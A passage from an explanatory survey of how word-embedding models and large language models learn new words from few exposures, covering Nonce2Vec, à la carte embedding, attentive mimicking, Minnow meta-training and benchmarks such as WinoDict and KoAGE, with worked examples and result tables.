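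The program then corrects its vectors. Rong (2014), in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*, derives the rule for the input vector v of the word in the middle:

new v = old v − α × sum of (σ(u · v) − t) × u

The sum runs over the real neighbor and the negative samples. Each has an output vector u and a correct answer t, which is 1 for the real neighbor and 0 for a negative sample. The part in brackets is the prediction error. v moves toward the real neighbor's vector if the model gave that neighbor too low a probability, and away from a negative sample's vector if the model gave that sample too high a probability. The learning rate α scales each move.

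Gensim, the implementation Herbelot and Baroni used, normally starts with a learning rate of 0.025. The rate is low so that no single example pushes a vector past its best position. Over many examples, the small moves add up. Rong compares them to strings that pull a vector toward its neighbors until it settles.

A simplified example without negative samples shows how little one of these moves changes the probability. Suppose the vector for "insulin" starts near zero and the output vector for "hormone" has a length of 2. The score is about 0, the probability is about 0.5 and the error is about −0.5. At a learning rate of 0.025, the program adds 0.025 × 0.5 = 0.0125 of the "hormone" vector to the "insulin" vector. The new score is 0.0125 × 2² = 0.05, which raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.51. At a learning rate of 1, the same step would add half of the "hormone" vector and raise the probability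 to 0.88.

Ordinary training also ignores much of the sentence. It uses a window of at most five words on each side of the target word, and often shrinks it at random. In "Insulin is a peptide hormone produced by beta cells in the pancreas", even the full window after "insulin" ends at "produced". Training also skips many occurrences of common words. With Mikolov and colleagues' formula and a typical setting, it drops about 97% of the occurrences of a word that makes up 1% of the text. These losses hardly matter for a word that occurs thousands of times.

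### What Herbelot and Baroni changed

Herbelot and Baroni assumed that the learner already has a large vocabulary, as an adult does, and meets one unknown word. They made five main changes:

- The new word's vector starts as the sum of the vectors of the known words in the sentence, instead of as random numbers.
- The learning rate starts at 1, forty times the usual value.
- The window covers 15 words on each side and does not shrink at random, and the program drops only extremely frequent words.
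- The program updates only the new word. At such a high rate, it would otherwise drag the vectors for "hormone" and "cells" toward whatever this one sentence happens to say.
- The learning rate falls as the program sees more of the new word.

The first change works because of how skip-gram vectors add. Mikolov and colleagues explain that a word's vector reflects which neighbors the word is likely to have, so adding two vectors roughly corresponds to multiplying the two sets of probabilities. Only words that fit both contexts get a high probability. For example, "Volga River" is one of the four nearest vectors to the sum of "Russian" and "river".

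The learning rate falls according to the formula

α = α₀ × e^(−λt)

where α₀ = 1, λ = 1/70, and t counts the pairs of the new word and a neighbor that the program has already processed.

| Pairs processed | 0 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 140 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.025 |

One sentence supplies at most 30 training pairs, 15 from each side of the new word, so the learning rate is still at least 0.65 when a definition ends. It takes about 258 pairs to fall to the normal value. The program also narrows the window by five words per side with each new sentence, to a minimum of three, so six sentences supply at most 78 pairs and leave the rate at about 0.33 or higher. The rate therefore stays well above normal throughout these tests.

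Herbelot and Baroni chose these values by testing seven starting learning rates from 0.5 to 20, along with different window sizes and numbers of negative samples. One pass through the sentence worked better than five, so the final system uses one.

### The two tests

For the first test, Herbelot and Baroni built the definitional dataset from Wikipedia articles with one-word titles, such as "Insulin" and "Albedo". They took the first sentence of each article and kept it if it had more than ten words and the title occurred at least 200 times in a separate web corpus. After sampling and checking by hand, they had 1,000 definitions, 700 for tuning the system and 300 for testing it.

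The model already had a vector for "insulin", learned from 1.6 billion words of Wikipedia. Herbelot and Baroni renamed this vector so that "insulin" became an unknown word, then had the system learn a new vector for it from the definition. They ranked all 259,376 vectors in the background space by their similarity to the new one and recorded the original's rank. They also averaged 1/rank over all the test words, a score that depends mainly on the words whose original vectors rank near the top.

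| Method | Median rank of the original vector | Average of 1/rank |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified word2vec | 111,012 | 0.00007 |
| Adding up all context words | 3,381 | 0.009 |
| Adding up, without function words | 861 | 0.037 |
| Nonce2Vec | 623 | 0.049 |

A random vector would have a median rank of about 130,000, so unmodified word2vec learned almost nothing. Nonce2Vec did far better, but much of the improvement comes from the sum it starts with. Leaving out words like "the" and "of" improves plain addition more than Nonce2Vec improves on the filtered sum. The second row, addition with every word included, comes from *A La Carte Embedding* (Khodak, Saunshi and colleagues, 2018).

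A median rank of 623 means that for half of the words, at least 622 other words were closer to the new vector than the right one was. The test is demanding because the original vector reflects every use of "insulin" in Wikipedia. Someone who has read one definition could not pass an equivalent test either, and might know that insulin is a hormone but be unable to tell it from other hormones.

In another respect, the test gives the model help that a reader who had never met the target word would lack. Khodak and colleagues note that it assumes including or excluding one word makes little difference to the background space. But the vectors for "pancreas" and "hormone" come from texts in which "insulin" often appeared near them.

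The second test used the chimera passages. Nonce2Vec's average correlations with human ratings were 0.33, 0.37 and 0.39 for two, four and six sentences, about the same as for plain addition, so its bolder training did not help here.

Nonce2Vec also proved hard to tune in *An Attention-Based Model for Predicting Contextual Informativeness and Curriculum Learning Applications* (2022), where its results were much more sensitive to the settings than those of word2vec or a related program. The learning rate that scored best on one measure could score worse on another.

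### Knowing which contexts are informative

Herbelot and Baroni gave a second explanation for the failure on the chimeras, besides the vagueness of the random sentences. Nonce2Vec always makes its largest changes at the start, but the most informative sentence did not always come first. If the first sentence is "I saw a wampimuk yesterday" and a later one describes wampimuks as hairy and sleeping behind trees, the program applies its highest learning rate to the sentence with almost no information about the word. They concluded that a learner has to judge how informative each context is and learn faster from the more informative ones.

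Wang and colleagues showed in the same year how much contexts differ. Instead of vectors, their model predicts properties, such as "has sleeves". It learns from two sources, lists of properties that people gave for about 500 familiar things and the grammatical contexts of those things in a large British corpus. The most successful version sorts contexts and properties into 50 shared topics. A topic might group the objects of "undo" and "wear" with properties of clothing. When the model meets an unknown word in one context, it computes

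P(property | context) = sum over topics of P(topic | context) × P(property | topic)

If the clothing topic has a probability of 0.9 given "undo", and "has sleeves" has a probability of 0.1 under that topic, the topic contributes 0.09 to the total probability of "has sleeves". Given only that somebody undid a gown, the model ranked being clothing, being long and having sleeves among the five most likely properties for "gown".

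Wang and colleagues scored each ranking of properties from 0 to 1. The context "undo" scored 0.70 for "gown", while "contemplate" scored 0.01, since people can contemplate anything. One exposure scored 0.21 on average across every occurrence of every test word, barely above the 0.16 from guessing common properties regardless of context. The best 20 contexts for each word averaged 0.47, better than the 0.36 the model reached after processing all of a word's occurrences. However, Wang and colleagues chose those 20 by checking them against the right answers, which no learner could do.

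They therefore looked for a sign that a learner could use to recognize a good context. The best one they found was how similar the known words in that context are to one another. For example, things that people undo resemble each other more than things that people contemplate. The 20 highest-scoring contexts averaged 0.35, about as good as the whole corpus. But on a smaller set of 72 animals, contexts chosen this way were no better than average. Properties describing the kind of thing a word names were the easiest to infer (0.62), and those describing what it looks like were the hardest (0.34).

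Kabbach, Gulordava and Herbelot (2019), in *Towards incremental learning of word embeddings using context informativeness*, built a measure of this sort into Nonce2Vec. They used a second version of word2vec, which predicts a missing word from its context, and measured how far the context narrows down the possibilities:

informativeness = 1 − (entropy of the predictions) / ln(size of the vocabulary)

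Entropy is highest when every word is equally likely, so in a vocabulary of four words, a context that fits all four equally well has an informativeness of 0. A context that fits only one has 1, and a context that leaves two equally likely has 0.5. The informativeness of a single context word is how much the context's informativeness drops when that word is removed. Kabbach and colleagues used this measure to leave out of the sum any word that made no positive difference. On the definitions, this worked better than dropping common words at random or by a frequency limit. For a definition of the company Honeywell, the right vector ranked 383rd when they added up every word and 85th when they added up only the informative words. A frequency limit had removed "international" and "company", which are common but useful here.

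Kabbach and colleagues repeated the whole definitional test with newer Wikipedia data, and the median ranks were as follows. In the last row, the learning rate for each context word also depends on how informative that word is.

| Method | Each word learned separately | Words learned one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up all context words | 5,969 | 6,461 |
| Adding up informative words only | 935 | 961 |
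| Original Nonce2Vec | 955 | 81,705 |
| Nonce2Vec with rates set by informativeness | 763 | 983 |

Adding only informative words therefore worked about as well as the full original Nonce2Vec. On the chimeras, it raised the six-sentence score from 0.31 to 0.42 but made no difference with two sentences, where there are fewer words to choose from.

### Learning one word after another

The last column of the table tests learning words one after another, which Herbelot and Baroni avoided by reloading the original background space before every test word. Kabbach and colleagues loaded the space once, added each new word to it, and let training change the old vectors too. The original Nonce2Vec then did almost as badly as unmodified word2vec.

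They give two reasons for the collapse. Summing gives all the new words similar vectors. More seriously, training on each sentence changes the vectors of the familiar words around the new one at a very high learning rate. When those familiar words appear in later definitions, their vectors are already distorted, so the damage compounds. According to complementary learning systems theory, the brain avoids this kind of damage by relying on the hippocampus at first.

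Freezing the old vectors, as the original system did, prevents this damage, but it also stops the system from revising old words when it learns new ones. A child who learns "wolf" may have to change what she means by "dog". Kabbach and colleagues' version can make such changes and still learn the definitions almost as well as before. It only partly repaired the damage on the chimeras, where the six-sentence score still fell from 0.42 to 0.27.

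### Practicing on known words

Khodak and colleagues improved on addition differently, with a method called à la carte embedding. They observed that all word vectors share a few directions that carry little information about any particular word, and that adding vectors amplifies these directions. Removing function words helps, but content words share these directions too.

An invented example illustrates the problem with vectors that have two positions, the first for the shared component and the second for the topic. The sum of the context vectors is (10, 2), the right vector is (1, 2), and a vague word has the vector (3, 0). The sum is closer to the vague word (cosine 0.98) than to the right vector (cosine 0.61). If the method shrinks the first position to a tenth of its value, the sum becomes (1, 2), which matches the right vector exactly.

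À la carte embedding learns what to shrink from words the model already knows. For each of them, it averages the vectors of the words around it in the corpus, and then it uses linear regression to find the one matrix A that best turns these averages into the words' actual vectors:

vector of a new word = A × (average of its context vectors)

For vectors of 400 numbers, the matrix A contains 160,000 numbers. Khodak and colleagues calculated it once, from words that occur at least 1,000 times in Wikipedia, and could then apply it to any new word without further training. The median rank on the definitional test fell to 165.5. On the chimeras, the scores were 0.36, 0.38 and 0.39 for two, four and six sentences, so plain addition without function words was still slightly better with six. They were not surprised, because they had trained the matrix to reproduce word vectors, not human judgments.

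In effect, the model learns to infer meanings from contexts on thousands of words before it is applied to the new one. Something similar may explain why children who know a few color words learn the next one more easily. Kabbach and colleagues object that the matrix stays fixed for a given corpus, so the method does not keep learning as a person does.

In *Learning Semantic Representations for Novel Words*, Schick and Schütze (2018) used the new word's spelling as well as its context. Readers can work out "unemployable" from its parts even when the sentence does not help, but they need the context to understand "cardigan". The form-context model learns a vector for each sequence of three to five letters and averages the vectors for the sequences in the new word. It also computes a context vector, much as à la carte embedding does, and mixes the two vectors with a weight that depends on both.

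The mixture reached a median rank of 49 on the definitional test, compared with 404.5 for spelling alone and 184 for context alone. Spelling alone placed "spies" near "pies" and "cakes", and the context corrected the mistake. For "hygiene", the definition pointed toward Greek goddesses and the spelling toward "hygienic". But the rank of 49 overstates what the model learned from one definition, since the words in this dataset are real and many have relatives in the vocabulary with similar spellings. Invented words like "valtuor" and "koba" have no such relatives. The context part alone did no better than à la carte embedding.

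Schick and Schütze's *Attentive Mimicking* then gave more weight to contexts that resemble one another. Given four sentences with "petfel", a made-up word for a blend of saxophone and harmonica, the model gave the most weight to the two about musical instruments. It scored 0.44 on six-sentence chimeras, the best of all these methods. The weighting cannot help with a single exposure, because there is no other context to compare.

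They also measured how many occurrences of a word ordinary training needs to learn a good vector. They cut frequent words down to a fixed number of occurrences and compared the resulting vectors with those learned from the full corpus. The table gives the average cosine between the two.

| Occurrences | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
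| Attentive mimicking | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Ordinary training overtakes the special method between 16 and 32 occurrences. This roughly answers Herbelot and Baroni's question of when a rare word stops being rare, at least for this model and corpus. It also supports the claim that word2vec needs a hundred or more examples to learn a good vector, but shows that a model that draws on its earlier training can get about halfway there with a few.

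### What replaced these methods

These methods date from when models stored one fixed vector per word. Larger language models did not immediately solve the problem. In *Rare Words* (2019), Schick and Schütze tested BERT, trained on about 3.3 billion words, by having it complete short sentences. It correctly identified a lime as a fruit, but its top guesses for a kumquat were "noun", "horse" and "dog". Giving BERT vectors from attentive mimicking improved its results on rare words, especially in naming opposites, but worsened them on some questions about frequent words.

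Newer large language models can use a new word directly from examples in the prompt, which makes a separate vector for the word unnecessary for most purposes. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, place Nonce2Vec and à la carte embedding in an earlier line of work that tried to fit a new word into an existing space of vectors.

Engineers still compute new vectors when they add tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes as units. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tests several ways to predict a new token's vector from the model's internal representations of the pieces it replaces. One of them, linear regression, is closely related to Khodak and colleagues' matrix. *Memory Tokens* (2025) extends Nonce2Vec's safeguard by freezing an entire language model except for one new token's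 vector. It trains that vector repeatedly on a single passage until the model can reproduce the passage from it.

Adding many tokens at once is harder. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes training only the new tokens' vectors on 600 billion tokens of text. The model still could not use the new vocabulary properly until the engineers trained the whole model further.

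## Minnow and large language models: new words learned from a prompt

If a user types the wampimuk sentence into a large language model and then asks whether wampimuks have fur, the model can answer from that sentence. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model uses the material in its prompt without changing its weights, which are the numbers it stored during training.

Like word2vec, a large language model stores one vector for each word or piece of a word, but it passes these vectors through many layers in which each position in the text draws on the positions before it. The representation at the second "wampimuk" in the prompt can therefore include information from "hairy" and "sleeping". Unlike the additive model, a language model has learned from its training text to weigh each earlier word and take account of its position, so it can in principle tell "a seb" from "sebbing".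 These representations disappear when the prompt ends, and the next prompt starts from the same weights.

When a model learns a word from a prompt, there is no single new vector to compare with a correct one, so researchers instead test whether the model can use the word in a sentence, define it or draw conclusions from it. This kind of learning also changed the objection about exposures, since the model does not need hundreds of instances of a word to use it.

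### Invented words in 2020 and 2022

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, includes a short demonstration of the model using invented words. The researchers gave it one example, defining a "whatpu" as a small, furry animal native to Tanzania and using the word in a sentence. They then defined five more invented words, and GPT-3 wrote a plausible sentence for each. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", which is awkward but includes a past tense that was not in the prompt. The researchers produced the examples in one sitting and left none out.

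Most of the sentences, however, barely test whether GPT-3 learned the full definitions. A "Burringo" was a car with very fast acceleration, and GPT-3 wrote about one that "my father drives to work every day", which could describe any car. A "Gigamuru" was a Japanese musical instrument, and GPT-3's sentence about playing it at home would suit a piano. The demonstration shows that GPT-3 picked up the broad category of each word, but gives little evidence that it learned anything more specific.

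*WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test with right and wrong answers. It uses pairs of sentences in which a single word settles what a pronoun refers to. If city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it refers to the demonstrators. Eisenschlos and colleagues replaced the deciding word with an invented one and supplied a dictionary definition, so that "to plest" meant to be scared of something or to want to avoid it. They made 496 problems this way from two existing collections, Winograd and WinoGrande. The table shows the percentage that PaLM, then Google's largest language model, answered correctly after five worked examples. Guessing would score 50%.

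| What the model received | Winograd | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| The original word | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| An invented word and a synonym | 88.4 | 78.2 |
| An invented word and its definition | 78.6 | 68.5 |
| A familiar word with a new definition | 75.6 | 60.4 |
| An invented word with no explanation | 52.0 | 51.9 |

Ten human volunteers, who did not have to be native speakers of English, scored 91.7% and 83.3% with the invented words and definitions. PaLM learned something from the definitions but scored 13 to 15 points lower. Replacing the definition with a synonym recovered more than half of the accuracy PaLM had lost compared with using the original word. PaLM therefore had more difficulty working out a meaning from a definition than attaching a known meaning to an unknown string of letters. The longest definitions were the hardest.

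The 78.6% is also a favorable figure because Eisenschlos and colleagues put the definition after the sentence, the order that worked best. When the definition came first, as a reader would expect, PaLM scored 72.2%. The smallest models scored close to chance.

PaLM learned invented words more easily than new meanings for familiar words, presumably because the old meanings interfered. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that process images, which learn new names more readily for unfamiliar objects than for objects that already have a name.

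A model could solve these problems by working out that "plest" means "fear" and swapping the words. To check, Eisenschlos and colleagues wrote twenty problems with definitions that match no single English word, such as "to wear a piece of clothing for the first time" (Spanish "estrenar"). PaLM scored 76%, about as well as before, so simple substitution probably does not explain its success.

### Practice at learning words

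GPT-3 and PaLM acquired in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text. Wang and colleagues (not the group that ran the "gown" experiments) asked whether a much smaller model could learn to learn words if it was trained directly on that task. They published their method, Minnow (Meta-training for IN-context learNing Of Words), in 2025.

Minnow trains a model in episodes. For each episode, the researchers take five sentences from a corpus that all contain the same fairly rare word. They replace the word with a placeholder, a special symbol in the model's vocabulary, and join the sentences into one sequence, separated by another special symbol. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with three sentences containing "ski". A blank marks the placeholder here, and the right-hand column describes what a good learner could know before reading each sentence.

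| Sentence | What the learner could already know |
|---|---|
| Susie learned to ___ last winter | Nothing about the word |
| People ___ on tall mountains where there's lots of snow | The word is a verb for something people learn to do |
| I saw Susie ___ fast down the snowy mountain | People do it on mountains, in snow |

The placeholder is the same in every episode. It may stand for "ski" in one and "Hittites" in another, so the model cannot store a meaning for it and has to infer one each time. The shared placeholder also removes spelling clues, which had helped Schick and Schütze's form-context model.

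The training objective is ordinary next-word prediction over the whole sequence:

loss = −[log P(sentence 1) + log P(sentence 2 | sentence 1) + … + log P(sentence 5 | sentences 1 to 4)]

Training adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. Suppose the model has reached "down the snowy" in the third sentence. If it gives "mountain" a probability of 0.01, that word adds 4.6 to the loss. If it has used the earlier sentences and gives "mountain" a probability of 0.2, the word adds only 1.6. Over thousands of episodes with different words, the model gets better at using the first few sentences to predict the next. Khodak and colleagues also trained their matrix on known words, but it could only transform an average of context vectors, whereas Minnow trains a whole network that also uses word order.

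### What the models learned from speech to children

Wang and colleagues trained models from scratch on about 5.8 million tokens of speech to North American children from the CHILDES archive, with 7,790 different words replaced by a placeholder. They also trained models on 7.8 million tokens from BabyLM, which combines child-directed speech with children's books, adult conversation and Wikipedia articles. Between word-learning episodes, the models trained on groups of unrelated sentences to learn the rest of the language.

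The researchers tested the model on words that had never appeared in its training. They gave it four example sentences for each of four new words, then another sentence that used one of the words. The model calculated how probable this sentence was after each word's examples, and the word whose examples made it most probable counted as the model's choice. The researchers compared the model with Llama-3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained on far more text. Scores are percentages of correct choices.

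| | Speech to children | Mixed corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 25 |
| Small model trained from scratch with Minnow | 72 | 77 |
| Llama-3 8B | 71 | 78 |
| Llama-3 8B after Minnow training | 79 | 87 |

A model trained on roughly as many words as a child might hear in a year matched Llama-3 8B, which had processed orders of magnitude more. The result is good evidence that learning a word from a few sentences does not require an enormous corpus. But the comparison somewhat favors the small model, which had been trained on this format. Llama-3 8B was given the sentences as a list in which "dax" replaced the new word, and it may have associated those letters with something else.

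The training is also less like a child's experience than the corpus suggests. Wang and colleagues rearranged real speech to children into lessons that children would not hear, with five sentences in a row using the same rare word, the word blanked out, and a marker between sentences. The experiment shows that the speech contains the relevant information and that a network can learn to use it, given suitable practice, but not that the same network would develop this ability from the speech in its original order.

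For the last row of the table, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B with Minnow but froze everything except the vectors for the placeholder and the separator. Nearly all of the eight billion parameters stayed the same, yet the model improved by eight or nine points. The most natural explanation is that it could already learn words this well and that the new symbols were a clearer cue to do so than "dax".

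A model can do fairly well at choosing among four random words by matching topics alone, since a sentence about snow probably belongs with other sentences about snow. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a second test with unrelated sentences, in which only grammar could help. The model read one sentence for each of two words, such as "A ___ needs two people" for a noun and "She ___ at the group" for a verb, then chose which word belonged in a new sentence, such as "The colonel ___ us to a hotel". Guessing would score 50%. Llama-3 8B scored 64%, and the version trained with Minnow scored 83%. From a single exposure, the model made the kind of inference that children in Roger Brown's study made from "a seb" and "sebbing". The researchers had not trained it on this task, so the improvement suggests that it had learned something more general than how to match topics.

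Wang and colleagues also had the models write new sentences and definitions, and used another model, GPT-4o, to judge which were better. GPT-4o preferred the Minnow version's sentences in three of four comparisons. The exception was the chimera passages, where the instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B did better without Minnow. The definitions were usually roughly right. From one sentence about a disappointing antique watch, the Minnow model defined "swiz" as something that is not genuine. The dictionary meaning is a trick or deception, so the model's definition captured fakeness but not the intent to deceive. Given four sentences about the Hittites, the model identified them as an ancient people, but one of its own sentences only repeated that they had lived in Turkey and another made a false claim about alchemy.

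Wang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their models learned from text alone, whereas people usually learn words along with the things they refer to. The corpora combine speech to many children, so no one child heard all of it. The models learned one word at a time and did not have to retain it while learning others. Llama-3 8B may have encountered some of the test words during its original training, but the models trained from scratch could not have. The researchers also do not know whether the models reach their answers in a humanlike way.

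### Words that people coined after the training ended

Real new words avoid the artificiality of "dax", but a model may have met them before. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, dealt with this by dating 4,271 recent Korean words and comparing each date with the end of each model's training data, its cutoff. They tested 21 models, among them GPT-5.6 sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model first defined a word by itself and then with one sentence that used it. In a separate task, it chose the word that belonged in a gap from four options. These are the percentages for words that appeared after the model's cutoff:

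| Model and cutoff | Definition from the word alone | Definition with one sentence | Filling the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, September 2024 | 21.2 | 49.4 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, January 2025 | 25.8 | 51.8 | 94.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, January 2026 | 11.2 | 41.8 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.6 sol, February 2026 | 19.5 | 41.5 | 100.0 |
| Average of 13 proprietary models | 11.1 | 31.2 | 83.3 |
| Average of 8 open-weight models | 1.1 | 15.3 | 59.8 |

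One sentence helped every model, and the strongest ones could then define about half of the words exactly. They could define some words without a sentence because many Korean coinages are compounds whose parts reveal the meaning. Others are blends that keep one syllable from each of several words, and models did much worse on these. The figures for the two models with 2026 cutoffs are less certain because only 237 words in the collection date from 2025 or 2026.

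The definition scores look low next to the gap-filling scores, but Kim and colleagues counted only exact definitions, as judged by a model from another company, and gave no credit for partly correct ones. The children who knew only that "chromium" named a color would fail by this standard. Gap-filling is easier, since a rough idea of the meaning is often enough to rule out the wrong options. The knowledge gained through fast mapping lies somewhere between what the two tasks require. The study tested only models, so it does not show how well Korean readers would define the same words from the same sentences.

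What a model learned about a word in training can also interfere with its use of new information in the prompt. Kim and colleagues asked models how a word had been formed, for example by blending or abbreviation, with and without its definition. The definition raised the proprietary models' accuracy by 10.8 points for words from after the training cutoff, but by only 3.3 points for older words. With definitions, the models were slightly less accurate on the older words than on the new ones. PaLM had a similar problem when a familiar word was given a new meaning.

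Other benchmarks also show that examples help, although they do not separate what a model remembers from what it infers. *KoNeoBench* (2026) tested models on Korean words from newspapers and reports that usage examples can substantially improve performance. For *CNeo-Bench*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 4,759 Chinese expressions, including "886", which sounds like "bye-bye" when read aloud. Without any examples, the best of 18 models, Kimi-K2.5, defined 68% correctly, and GPT-5.1 defined 51%. Three strong models all failed on 1,058 of the expressions. Providing up to three in-context examples fixed a substantial share of these failures, but a noticeable number remained.

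### Using a new word the way speakers would

Knowing a word also includes knowing how it combines with others. Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, tested this with nonce words in unusual constructions. English speakers readily say "I drank the bottle" to mean its contents, but would hardly say "I broke the wine" to mean the bottle.

In one experiment, four sentences showed that a "glempkit" was a container by describing Jim rinsing it, putting it on the stove, corking it and lifting it by the rim. Another four showed that a "tropmir" was a substance. The model then had to say which was more natural, sipping the glempkit or chipping the tropmir. Two human judges chose the glempkit 94% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 75% of the time and Qwen3-32B 85%, while several smaller models were close to guessing. The correct choice requires inferring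 what kind of thing the word names and then using that knowledge in a sentence where the word does not literally fit, which the larger models could often do.

They did worse at avoiding phrases that speakers do not say. English speakers say "the sleeping cat" but not "the asleep cat", and they treat "afraid", "awake" and similar adjectives the same way. In 2011, Boyd and Goldberg showed that people partly extend this habit to invented words. Their participants put invented adjectives like "asneld" before the noun 62% of the time, compared with 88% for other invented adjectives. With real words, GPT-5.4 showed the human pattern, putting adjectives like "asleep" before the noun 22.5% of the time and the others 95% of the time. With invented words, GPT-5.4 did not show this pattern. It put words like "asneld" before the noun 75% of the time and the others 65% of the time.

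When Bonial and colleagues asked the models directly, the models sorted the invented adjectives into the two types almost perfectly, but they did not apply the restriction when choosing a sentence. Bonial and colleagues suggest that text shows what people say but not what they avoid, so training a model to predict the next word does not directly teach it avoidance. The comparison with people is imperfect, because Boyd and Goldberg's participants produced sentences and the models chose between two. Still, each model's choices for real and invented words can be compared, and the difference is large.

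Connecting words such as "because" and "although" can also reveal what a new word means. If someone says, "Because I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", wugs are not leafy vegetables. Replacing "because" with "although" implies that wugs are leafy vegetables. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters on 740 such statements, each put into 12 differently worded prompts.

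Most of the models beat guessing on "because" and similar words, but all 17 were at chance on "although", "even though" and others that express a contrast. A model with extra training in step-by-step reasoning did best on everything else, scoring 82% on statements like "I like wugs, for example, daxes are nice". Larger models did better than smaller ones when the researchers replaced the nonce words with real ones, but not with the nonce words themselves. The models had apparently been relying on what they knew about real things such as vegetables, which they could not do with nonce words. Brubaker and colleagues did not test models larger than these, so the failure may not extend to the strongest ones. Sentences with "although" are also harder for people to process, according to studies of brain activity.

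### A word in the prompt and a word in the weights

All of these models lose the word when the prompt ends. In that respect, in-context learning resembles a child's referent selection more than retention. To keep a word, a model has to store it in its weights, usually through fine-tuning, which continues its training on new examples.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added new words for kinds of answers to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google. As in *Memory Tokens*, training changed only the new word's vector. For example, the researchers added "Give me a ___ answer" to many questions, with the new word in the blank, and paired each question with a one-sentence reply. They trained the vector until the model produced such replies itself.

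Across seven concepts, such as short, flattering or wrong answers, the new words moved the model's behavior an average of 92% of the way from its usual answers to those in the training data. But each word took 2,100 training examples, far more than in fast mapping, although the examples only had to teach a single vector.

The model could also describe some of the words it had learned, although no example had defined them. It described the word for wrong answers as meaning answers that lack completeness, coherence or meaning. Hewitt and colleagues checked such descriptions by putting them in the prompt in place of the word, and on average this moved the model's behavior 83% of the way. Some of the model's synonyms would baffle a person. It gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a one-sentence answer. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its replies fell from 43 sentences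 to 16 on average. A stored vector can thus produce the right behavior even when the model relates it to other words in ways no speaker would.

Hewitt and colleagues also tried putting examples in the prompt instead of training a new word. With ten examples, the small model did much worse than with the trained vector, while the stronger Gemini-2.5-Pro did quite well. In a separate experiment, five examples in the prompt got short answers from the small model 92% of the time, against 74% for a trained word. For a subtler concept (answers that another model would find more probable), the examples worked 28% of the time and the trained word 67%. The better method therefore depends on the model and on how easily a few examples convey the concept.

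### The same facts, stored or in view

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two routes more directly. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, and invented words to make sure the information was new. One set of sentences included "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model then had to say whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Each of the hundred comparisons appeared ten times in the training data, with different opening words.

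The model usually did better with the sentences in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. The gap was largest on an existing set of facts about fictional celebrities. After fine-tuning on sentences that gave a person's name and then a description, the model scored close to zero when asked for the name given the description. With all the facts in its prompt, it was nearly perfect. Fine-tuning makes words more probable in the order in which they occurred, which does little to help the model produce them in the reverse order. When both halves of a sentence are in the prompt, the model can use either to find the other.

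Lampinen and colleagues' largest dataset came closest to a test of vocabulary learning. They took 110 real categories of animals and objects and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, so that dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". They then wrote 2,200 short articles using these words and tested whether a model could infer, for example, that gruds are rony because gruds are abmes and abmes are rony. The model did so more often with the articles in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them.

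For some categories, the articles stated only the broader group to which the category belonged, much like hearing once that a wampimuk is a mammal and having to work out the rest. These questions were hard for both methods, and the prompt gave hardly any advantage. The length of the prompt may be one reason. The researchers had to leave out seven eighths of the documents for their largest sets because the model's answers got worse as the prompt grew. In-context learning from one sentence among hundreds is harder than the tests with short prompts suggest.

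Fine-tuning does better in other comparisons. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, noted that earlier studies had compared models of different sizes. When they controlled for size, models fine-tuned on a few examples could generalize well to unfamiliar kinds of test. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used the grammars of invented formal languages and found that fine-tuning taught a language better than examples in the prompt did, when the test sentences came from the same language. The advantage that Lampinen and colleagues found for prompts therefore appears mainly when the model has to combine or reverse facts, which people do routinely with the words they know.

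How well a stored fact generalizes also depends on what the model had learned before. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, fine-tuned eleven models on new labels for familiar things, such as "crab" for Paris. A hidden rule gave the same label to everything that shared an answer in some relation the model already knew. The models could often extend a label to items they had not seen in training, but only for some relations. How easily a simple linear calculation could read the shared answer from a model's internal representations mattered more than whether the model could recall the original facts. If this holds for words, a model should store a new word most usefully when it names a category that the model already represents clearly. A reader who realizes that "yerge" means a magazine has the same advantage, because the reader already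 knows what a magazine is.

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes updates to a model's weights that replace the examples in a prompt. Without any examples, the updated models did about as well as the original model with eight examples. Adding one example to the prompt lowered the updated models' scores by 5 to 18 points, because the updates had been fitted to prompts without examples.

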